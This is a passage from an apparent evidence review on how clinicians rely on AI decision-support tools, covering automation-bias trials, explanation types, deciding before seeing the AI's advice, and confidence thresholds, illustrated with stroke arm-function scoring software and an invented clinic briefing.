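Those cases were the most harmful. When the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those who had already accepted CORA's answer may have rated its sources more generously. Still, apparent support from a source, which helped physicians correct their own errors, was also associated with giving up right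 answers.

### Colleagues' views and stated accuracy

Colleagues' opinions of a tool are useful when they have checked its results against another source. If ten therapists recommend it because they all heard the same enthusiastic talk, their recommendations count as one piece of evidence. Wide use doesn't prove that a tool works either, as hospitals found with Epic's first sepsis model. A specific remark, such as "it misses leaning when the patient wears a loose shirt", is more useful than a general recommendation because the clinic can test it.

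Seeing a tool's performance figures can make clinicians trust it more. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found one in which this happened. Whether that trust is justified depends on where the figures came from. Some participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, distrusted the advice because they knew nothing about how the developers had trained the system. One asked whose recommendations it was using, which is a good question about the reference standard.

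### How well clinicians act on these cues

Clinicians can often sense that advice is poor and still follow it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 vignettes (short descriptions of fictional patients), each with a recommendation that the team had prepared using GPT-4. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

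On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than the right ones. Yet they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%), even though they learned after each vignette whether the advice had been right. People who trusted one recommendation also tended to trust the next, which suggests that trust carries over, although some people may simply rate everything highly.

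In this pilot study, nobody checked the participants' credentials, and the team counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Still, the result suggests that clinicians who doubt a score won't necessarily reject it.

### What therapists ask for

*Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (Lee, Choo and Thilarajah, 2024) reports what clinicians said they would want to know before using a stroke assessment tool. Onboarding means introducing people to a system, and XAI means explainable AI. The study interviewed ten stroke therapists, a speech therapist, a medical social worker and four students for 60 to 80 minutes each.

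The tool judged whether a patient's exercise had full range of motion, was smooth and was free of compensation. The developers had trained it on 300 exercises by 15 stroke survivors. The interviewers gave its performance as F1-scores of 82% for range of motion, 79% for smoothness and 77% for compensation. The F1-score combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged movements that were really faulty, and recall is the share of faulty movements that the tool flagged. If a tool flags 50 movements, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40 faulty ones, its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1-score is 62%.

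Most participants found it hard to say what score would be good enough. Those who named a figure mostly chose between 80% and 90%. The speech therapist would accept 70% to 80% from a tool used only as a reference, but wanted at least 95% from one working independently. The therapists who scored the ARAT for Ahmed and Rikakis agreed with each other less often than that.

The participants wanted a benchmark to compare the score with, such as how often therapists agree with each other. They also asked how the tool performs on difficult tasks, borderline cases and different camera positions. Several wanted to know its practical benefits, such as how much time it saves, how much it improves on a therapist's decisions and whether patients do better.

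The clinicians also wanted to try the tool, because they learn to trust colleagues by working with them. They said they go to people with relevant experience and come to rely on them after working together repeatedly. Some added that audits should continue after the trial period, and that good reports from colleagues at other sites would make them trust a tool more.

Explaining how a tool works did not make its behaviour easy to predict. After the explanation, Lee and colleagues asked the 16 participants to guess the tool's three outputs for a new patient, and only 3 got all of them right. Experience with technology did not predict who would do well, and an occupational therapist who reported the most experience got none right. A clinic should therefore check what staff have understood, including those who are good with computers.

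The interviews show what people ask for, which may differ from what helps them decide well. The participants saw slides and never used the tool with a patient.

According to Lee and colleagues' summary, an earlier study, *"Hello AI"* by Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), found that pathologists wanted to know a model's strengths, limitations and design objective. The objective matters because developers can tune a tool to miss few faults or to raise few false alarms. The therapists in the later interviews also asked about strengths and limitations, but put more emphasis on benchmarks, benefits and trying the tool.

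The later interviews also showed that the stroke tool's developers and therapists had different goals. The developers trained the tool to reproduce a therapist's assessment, but therapists want their patients to improve, and a tool can match their assessments without helping with that.

### Learning from examples

*Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) then tested one way of introducing a tool. Sixteen therapists assessed videos of stroke survivors raising a cup to the mouth. They judged each video first without the tool's output and then with it.

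One version showed the therapists the three measurements that most influenced the output, compared between the patient's two arms. The other also let them explore similar recordings from the training data and see how the tool had performed and how well therapists had agreed on each one. Every therapist used both versions, with eight videos in each, and the tool was wrong on four of the eight.

| | Measurements only | Measurements and examples |
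|---|---|---|
| F1-score when the tool was right, alone → with tool | 84 → 88 | 87 → 88 |
| F1-score when the tool was wrong, alone → with tool | 79 → 68 | 86 → 79 |
| F1-score on all videos, alone → with tool | 81 → 78 | 86 → 84 |
| Right final decisions | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Time per assessment | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the examples led to better-calibrated reliance on the tool. When therapists had seen the examples, wrong outputs lowered the F1-score by 7 points instead of 11, but right outputs raised it by 1 point instead of 4. The therapists may simply have relied on the tool less, whether it was right or wrong.

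The difference in correct decisions is too small to be conclusive. With 16 therapists making eight final assessments each, 0.7 percentage points is about one decision out of 128. (The paper's discussion gives the gain as 2.7%, which does not match its own results.) The therapists' unaided scores also differed by 5 points between the conditions, before the tool's output could affect them, so differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance.

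The 15 seconds saved per assessment is more promising, and showing examples takes little extra work once the software exists. A clinic could reasonably include the examples, but should not count on them to prevent over-reliance.

### Whether training is enough

Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians with general training in AI resist wrong advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

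Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. Twenty-two physicians, chosen at random, received unmodified recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the team's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the grades covered the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final choice and the next steps.

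| | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six vignettes. If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, reasoning scores on those three fell by about 28 points. Participants did not have to follow or even read the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

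In the trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had received 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every physician had received it. Untrained physicians might have done worse. There is little other evidence, but Jackson and colleagues found one study in which education about AI did not change clinicians' trust.

General training also leaves out what a therapist most needs to know about a particular tool. A therapist can understand how language models produce false statements and still not know that one ARAT program gives too many 3s.

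### A reminder next to each recommendation

The same group next tried giving physicians information at the moment they needed it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians. Each evaluated six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three vignettes contained planted errors. A nudge changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to choose. Only the treatment group saw the nudge in this trial, which had two parts.

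The top of the panel showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test questions. Each recommendation had a confidence rating and a coloured light beside it. The rating was the average from three models, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry of the same title lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. The registered plan also gives the rule for the colours. The figures below assume, for illustration, that ChatGPT scored 80% on the test questions.

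| Light | Rule | Example of three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | 60%, 75% and 90% (average 75%) |
| Orange | Average above its usual accuracy but below 100% | 85%, 90% and 95% (average 90%) |
| Green | All three models at 100% | 100%, 100% and 100% |

The rule makes green hard to earn, and the plan kept a safety warning on the screen even then.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be small. Qazi and colleagues gave both parts of the nudge to the same physicians, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the accuracy figure, the lights or the combination made the difference.

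It also cannot show how much of the harm from wrong advice the nudge prevented, because no group received error-free advice. Subtracting 7.6 from the 14 points lost in the earlier trial would not give a sound estimate, because that trial had different physicians and a different model.

The lights depend on the rating models catching errors. Models may spot errors that researchers planted in a recommendation more easily than errors the models would make themselves. If all three models miss the same error, a wrong recommendation can get a green light, which is worse than no light. An ARAT tool would need its own test of this kind before a clinic could use coloured signals for its scores.

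### What planted errors can show about ordinary practice

Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when a clinician gets wrong advice, but not how often that happens in practice. In the first Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations were wrong for the physicians who received errors, whereas xAARA disagreed with the clinicians' consensus on about 6% of exercises.

average loss = share of advice that is wrong × loss when it is wrong

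When half the advice is wrong and scores fall by 28 points on those cases, the average loss is 14 points. If only 6% were wrong and scores fell by the same amount on those cases, the average loss would be 1.7 points. A tool that helps on the other 94% of cases could easily make up for that.

The loss on each wrong case may grow as errors become rarer, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For the most experienced,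 it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study had no comparison group that began without the ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how much they contributed to the drop.

Unlike a clinician reading a fixed vignette, a therapist can also ask the patient to sit back and repeat the lift. This protects against wrong scores, but only if the therapist suspects an error. A therapist who accepts a plausible 3 has no reason to ask for another attempt, so many scores that clinicians don't doubt will go unchecked.

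Other differences make clinical practice harder than the experiments. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, and no patients were waiting. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which time limits lowered the accuracy of clinicians working alone, while those with an AI tool relied on it and maintained their accuracy. Relying on the tool helps when it is right, but clinicians in a hurry may also miss more of its mistakes.

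Results from real clinics are scarce, and only 2 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in one. A more recent randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying but weak evidence about rare errors, because a few doctors could follow bad advice without changing the overall pattern of the notes.

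Clinics can use planted errors in training. A clinic might choose 20 recordings from its local test, including six that the tool scored wrongly. Therapists would score each recording, see the tool's score, decide whether to change their own, and then learn what the panel decided. This would give them the trial period that the interviewed therapists wanted, with enough errors to learn from. The trainer should explain afterwards that the session contained far more errors than usual, or staff may leave expecting the tool to get three in ten scores wrong.

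Such a session may not be enough. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians received feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Staff therefore also need something to refer to when they have forgotten the session and a score looks doubtful.

### A one-page briefing

Developers sometimes supply a model card, a structured summary of how they built and tested a model. Lee and colleagues found that clinicians also needed plain language and guidance on what to do with an output. A clinic can provide these in its own briefing, which should compare the tool's accuracy with how closely therapists agree with one another, give results for each grade and state when to score without the tool. The briefing should also make clear that staff may overrule the tool. Some participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried that they could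 lose their colleagues' trust or face legal trouble if they ignored AI advice, and one thought this would be hardest for junior doctors.

The example below is for a clinic about to use xAARA. It uses real published figures, but the clinic's results and rules are invented.

| **Using xAARA to score the ARAT** | |
|---|---|
| What does it do? | It scores each task from 0 to 3 using video from three cameras. It passes uncertain cases to a therapist. |
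| What did the developers design it to do? | Match therapists' scores. It does not choose treatment. |
| How accurate is it? | It matched therapists on 94 of every 100 tasks in the developers' study. The figure may be nearer 88 if we count tasks on which therapists disagreed. Two therapists match each other on about 86. |
| Whom did they test it on? | 88 stroke survivors in one clinical setting. We have since tested it here. |
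| Which scores are most reliable? | 0s and 1s. Outside clinicians accepted all of them, and nearly all the 2s. |
| Which scores need the most care? | 3s. Outside clinicians rejected a third of them. In our test, the panel changed 21 of 85 to a 2, usually because the patient had leaned forward. |
| When must I score without it? | If the patient has a splint, a tremor or a missing finger, or if a camera has moved or the object hides the hand. |
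| How do I use a score? | Write down your own score first. If the two differ, replay the video or repeat the task. Never skip the easier tasks in a group because of a 3 that only the software gave. |
| May I overrule it? | Yes, always, and you do not need permission. Note the reason in a few words. |
| What if I see a mistake? | Expect one or two in a full test of 19 tasks. Tell the lead therapist if a score is wrong by two points or more, or if you see the same mistake three times. |
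| What should we gain? | Faster scoring and fewer differences between therapists. We do not yet know whether we will get either, and will report after three months. |
| When does this page expire? | In six months, or as soon as the supplier updates the software. The lead therapist will then repeat our test. |

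## Checking a single score: own judgement first, then the explanation

The briefing asks therapists to write down their own score before they look at the software's. They could instead look at the software's score first, or only when in doubt. This choice affects how much time the software saves and how strongly its score influences the therapist's.

| Order | Time | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
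| Software's score first, then confirm or change it | Least, because the therapist can accept a score after a quick look | Any wrong score that looks plausible |
| Own score first, then compare | A full assessment, plus time to settle differences | Errors that the therapist and the software share |
| Own score, with the software only when in doubt | A full assessment, plus a look at the software in a few cases | Errors the therapist feels sure about |

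In a live ARAT session, the therapist watches every lift anyway, so writing down a score first adds only a few seconds. Scoring first adds more time when the session is recorded. At the pace of Ahmed and Rikakis's therapists, scoring all 19 tasks from video takes about 51 minutes. Someone who only confirmed the software's scores could finish much sooner, but largely by watching less closely.

Consulting the software only when in doubt is reasonable if confident clinicians are usually right. Jackson and colleagues cite a skin cancer study that advised experts who are confident in their first diagnosis to ignore AI support or not use it at all. Under this rule, a therapist who overlooks the leaning patient's trunk will confidently give a 3 without opening the software.

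### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull that an early piece of information has on a later judgement, even when the information is wrong or irrelevant. Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice with this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a therapist gives a patient an ARAT total of 45, sees that the software gave 51, and settles on 48. The therapist moved 3 of the 6 points towards the software's score, so the weight given to the advice is 3 / 6 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the therapist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Moving part of the way is often sensible, since two independent opinions of similar quality are usually better than one, but it does harm when people move as far towards bad advice as towards good.

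In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. Their accuracy improved overall, but the AI's estimate influenced their answers nearly as much as their own first estimate did. In about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, an expert moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

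Some of the 7% may have nothing to do with the AI. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so the study cannot show how often they would have changed their minds anyway.

### The evidence for deciding first

Much of the case for deciding first comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers tested three "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept advice. One made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, one showed the suggestion only on request, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants, who were online workers, looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

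| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that correct answers fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting.

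There is little clinical evidence on whether clinicians should make their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and some of it favours seeing the AI's first. Only one of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed compared the two orders, and its clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment. This may be because being swayed by the AI helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. A therapist scoring the ARAT has less to gain from being swayed, since xAARA probably matches a therapist about as often as another therapist does.

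Deciding first also resembles the way doctors consult each other. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an article about an experiment with chest X-rays, notes that physicians often review a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice and discussing it. In the experiment, wrong advice misled physicians whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist.

The strongest practical reason for therapists to decide first is that it leaves a record of whether they agreed with the software or gave in to it. A therapist who has already written down a 2 will also notice if the software's score is different, which is the easiest available sign that one of the scores may be wrong.

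The therapist should keep that first score out of the software until the software has produced its own. If the software's input includes a note such as "patient leaned, scored 2", its score is no longer independent of the therapist's. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) describe this risk in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*.

### Three kinds of explanation

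Once the two scores differ, the therapist can look at why the software chose its score. An invented tool shows how the main kinds of explanation work. It times each lift, measures how far the trunk moves, and calculates:

points = 10 − seconds taken − 0.5 × centimetres of trunk movement

The AI gives a score of 3 for more than 3 points and a score of 2 otherwise. For the disputed lift, it measures 4 seconds and 4 centimetres, so the lift gets 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 points and a score of 3.

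**Important features** are the measurements that most influenced the score. Suppose the average lift takes 6 seconds with 5 centimetres of trunk movement and scores 1.5 points. The patient's speed adds 2 points and the steadier trunk adds 0.5, so the tool lists speed as the main reason for the 3. For an X-ray, the equivalent is often a heatmap, which colours the areas that most affected the output.

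**Similar past patients** are people in the training data whose recordings have nearly the same measurements as the current patient's. The tool might show three lifts of about 4 seconds, all of which therapists scored 3. If the therapist plays the recordings and sees that those patients kept their backs against the chair, they are a poor match for the current patient.

**Counterfactuals** describe what would change the score. Here, the lift would score 2 if the trunk had moved 6 centimetres or the lift had taken 5 seconds. The therapist can then check whether the trunk really moved less than 6 centimetres.

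All three describe the software's calculation, which may leave out something that matters. If the tool did not measure the trunk, its list of features would omit the trunk and its counterfactuals would mention only time. A therapist who has just seen a patient lean should treat that omission as a warning.

### Counterfactuals tested with stroke therapists

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, compared two of these kinds of explanation. Seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no such experience watched videos of stroke survivors raising a cup to the mouth. They judged range of motion and compensation, first on their own and then with the AI's output.

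In one condition, participants saw the three most important features, compared between the patient's two arms. In the other, they also saw counterfactuals, such as how far the range of elbow movement would have to fall for the AI to change its score from full to limited motion. Each condition had eight assessments, five of which the AI got wrong.

| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in F1-score after wrong outputs, features only | 8.6 points | 18.0 points |
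| Fall in F1-score after wrong outputs, with counterfactuals | 2.8 points | 14.0 points |
| Effect of counterfactuals on accepting wrong outputs | 11 fewer out of 35 | 28 fewer out of 50 |
| Effect of counterfactuals on rejecting right outputs | 6 more out of 21 | 4 more out of 30 |
| Time per assessment, features only → with counterfactuals | 49 → 70 seconds | 63 → 80 seconds |

Both groups over-relied on wrong outputs even though they had committed to an answer first. Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%, but that figure is the net gain in right decisions (29 out of 136). With counterfactuals, participants accepted 39 fewer wrong outputs but also rejected 10 more right ones.

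The laypeople became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the therapists mostly became more sceptical. They rejected an extra 31% of the wrong outputs and an extra 29% of the right ones. This helped in the experiment because most of the outputs were wrong. If therapists reacted the same way to a tool that got 6 of 100 scores wrong, they would avoid about two errors and reject about 27 more right scores. They would probably be less sceptical of a tool that was usually right. The percentages are also rough, because there were only seven therapists.

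A clinic can avoid much of this problem by showing counterfactuals only when the therapist and the software disagree. In the earlier example, the therapist is right on 90% of lifts, the software is right on 85%, and both are wrong on 5%, so they disagree on 15 lifts in 100. The software is wrong on ten of those, or two-thirds, which is close to the share in the experiment. Showing fewer counterfactuals also saves time. An extra 21 seconds per task would add almost seven minutes across all 19 ARAT tasks, but only about one minute across the two or three disputed tasks.

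Participants rated their trust in the AI at 74 out of 100 with features alone and 45 with counterfactuals, although the AI was right on only 37.5% of the cases in both conditions. They also found that the counterfactuals, which came as text, took more effort to use and were more frustrating. One therapist said the features chart was faster to read.

### Explanations of a biased model

Clinicians can be misled by a faulty AI even when they see an explanation that reveals the fault. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed this in a 2023 experiment, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The team gave descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic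 obstructive pulmonary disease, and were right 73% of the time without AI.

The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray. For a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

| Change in accuracy from 73% | Without explanation | With heatmap |
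|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost, with a confidence interval from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. They may have helped a little, but most of the loss remained. To benefit from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that bone density is a poor sign of pneumonia, and then discount the model's confident diagnosis. The FDA has called for developers to let clinicians review a model's logic, but this experiment suggests that review alone is a weak safeguard.

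Other studies give mixed results. Of the 13 that Jackson and colleagues found on explanations and performance, five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), one of the five that reported an improvement, tested only correct advice. An explanation that made clinicians more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, would look helpful in such a study.

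Much of the benefit may also come from the AI's answer alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Reasoning that a physician can trace

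Newer systems can show their working in more detail. An agentic AI system chooses and uses outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it works on a problem. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without such tools, and also included the older GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases that included medical images.

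In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine is unsafe for people with asthma like hers, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician could confirm this in the guideline in a minute or two.

The physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. Yet they ranked 23.9% of its wrong answers as the ones they would most readily adopt, compared with 27.4% for the same model without tools, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

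Both figures are hard to interpret because the physicians had to rank the three models' answers, so a wrong answer came first whenever all three were wrong. The physicians also treated no patients and made no diagnoses of their own. The study provides good evidence that physicians like reasoning they can trace, but little evidence on whether such reasoning prevents errors.

### Adapting the explanation to the user's trust

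An explanation may help doctors who are sceptical of the AI but not those who trust it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 diagnostic problems each, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. For each problem, the doctors chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI.

| When the doctor first disagreed with the AI | Trust high | Trust low | Otherwise |
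|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong AI diagnosis | 26% | – | 8% |
| Rejected a right AI diagnosis | – | 68% | 40% |

The team then had the AI give reasons for its recommendation when users' trust was low, and reasons why the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. Across experiments with doctors and laypeople, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, which makes sense because extra time gives a sceptical doctor no new reason to accept the advice.

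This would be hard to automate in a clinic. The researchers asked users to rate their trust after every problem, and found that they could not predict trust well enough from behaviour alone. The doctors also learned the right answer each time, which therapists rarely do. But a therapist can apply the idea without software, by looking for a reason the next score might be wrong after accepting many in a row, or a reason it might be right after catching a bad mistake.

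### When an explanation is worth reading

These results make more sense if explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than redoing the assessment. A doctor can quickly check a guideline about asthma and adenosine, but has to read the X-ray again to judge whether the area highlighted on a heatmap justifies a diagnosis of pneumonia. Rosbach and colleagues note that the difficulty of verifying an output may itself contribute to automation bias.

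This is a high standard for ARAT scoring, because a therapist can already replay a four-second lift quickly. Given the explanation "The trunk moved 4 centimetres", a therapist knows which camera view to open and what to look for. "Speed was the most important feature" is no help to a therapist who has no doubts about the speed.

People can check an explanation badly even when it is easy to check. For example, sources from CORA, a dermatology system, misled physicians. The explanation also has to be relevant to the point in dispute. If the dispute is about whether the patient leaned, a correct timing of four seconds is no evidence either way.

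Some people will object that preventing errors is only one purpose of explanations. Jackson and colleagues define explainable AI partly by its aim of making a system accountable. If a patient loses therapy because of a score, the clinic should be able to find out what the score was based on. New therapists can also learn from explanations, for example that trunk movement affects the grade, and engineers can use them to find faults such as the reliance on bone density.

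These are good reasons to have explanations, but they don't mean a therapist must read one before every decision. The software can store them for audits, complaints and teaching. A clinic should judge each use of explanations separately, by its results, because an explanation that teaches students well may still make a wrong score more convincing to a busy therapist.

### A procedure for one score

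The procedure below uses the leaning patient and the invented tool. The lift was the hardest of the grasp tasks.

1. **Score the lift and write down the reason.** The therapist writes "2, leaned forward, back left the chair" before opening the software's score.
2. **Compare the scores.** The software gave a 3. If both had given a 2, the therapist would have recorded it and moved on. If both had given a 3, a quick look at the trunk would still have been worthwhile, because 3s are where xAARA's reviewers found most to reject.
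3. **Name the point in dispute.** Both agree that the patient finished the lift in four seconds. The dispute is about the trunk.
4. **Find one claim in the explanation that bears on it.** The tool measured 4 centimetres of trunk movement and would have given a 2 at 6 centimetres.
5. **Check that claim against the video or the patient.** The therapist replays the side view. The patient's back clearly leaves the chair and the trunk moves well over 6 centimetres, but a loose shirt hides much of the movement from the front camera. If the view were unclear, the therapist would ask the patient to repeat the lift.
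6. **Apply the clinic's written definition.** This clinic gives a 2 when the trunk leaves the back of the chair, so the score stays at 2. If the replay had shown the patient's back against the chair throughout, the therapist would have changed it to a 3.
7. **Record both scores and the reason for the final one.** "Software 3, final 2, trunk movement under-measured, loose shirt" is enough. The therapist then tests the other grasp tasks, since a 2 on the hardest task does not allow them to be skipped.

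Step 5 can also show that the software measured the trunk correctly and gave a 3 anyway. In that case its scoring rule differs from the clinic's, and it will make the same mistake with every patient who leans that far. The therapist keeps the 2 and reports the difference to the lead therapist, because correcting one score will not fix the others.

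## Confidence scores and the threshold for human review

A clinic with hundreds of recordings may not have time for a therapist to check every score in this way. Many tools therefore attach a confidence score to each output, and the clinic sets a threshold below which a clinician reviews the case. Otherwise, the software's score stands. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on classifiers that can leave a case unclassified. This method works only if the tool assigns low confidence to most of its wrong scores.

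### How software calculates confidence

Software that scores a lift usually assigns a probability to each of the four grades and gives the most probable grade as its score. The three lifts below are invented examples.

| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Highest probability | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift A | 0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Lift B | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
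| Lift C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The simplest confidence score is the highest class probability:

confidence = the largest of p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread, so a high value means low confidence:

entropy = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

The result is in bits, and a grade with a probability of 0 adds nothing. The maximum is 2 bits, reached when all four grades are equally likely. Dividing by that maximum gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (all grades equally likely). *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) uses this measure to look for errors in medical scans. For lift B, the entropy is −(0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6) = 0.97 bits, or 0.49 after dividing by 2.

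Lifts B and C have the same highest probability, but C has higher entropy because the software has not ruled out any grade. In practice, the two measures usually flag the same cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared them on photographs of animals and other subjects in ten categories, and they ranked the images almost identically. ARAT software will probably show the same pattern, since most of its uncertainty is between grades 2 and 3.

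A third method measures how far a recording is from known cases. Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, used it for stroke exercises. Their software finds the centre of each grade's training recordings, measures the new recording's distance (d) from each centre, and divides by the largest distance observed:

closeness = 1 − d / largest distance

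confidence in a grade = e^closeness / (sum of e^closeness over all grades)

Suppose a lift is 8, 6, 3 and 2 units from the centres of grades 0 to 3, and the largest distance is 10. The closeness values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the confidence in grade 3 is:

2.23 / (1.22 + 1.49 + 2.01 + 2.23) = 0.32

The number looks low because the formula compresses its results into a narrow range. With four grades, even a lift exactly at the centre of grade 3 and as far as possible from the other grades would score only 0.48. A threshold of 80% might suit the highest class probability, but with this formula it would send every case to a clinician.

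The formula also misses some unusual patients. If the lift were 2 units further from every centre, its confidence would still be 0.32, because confidence depends only on the differences between the distances. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) instead measures how far a case is from a whole set of reference cases, using the Mahalanobis distance. For a single measurement, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training lifts took 6 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2, a 12-second lift has a distance of 3, whichever grade it most resembles.

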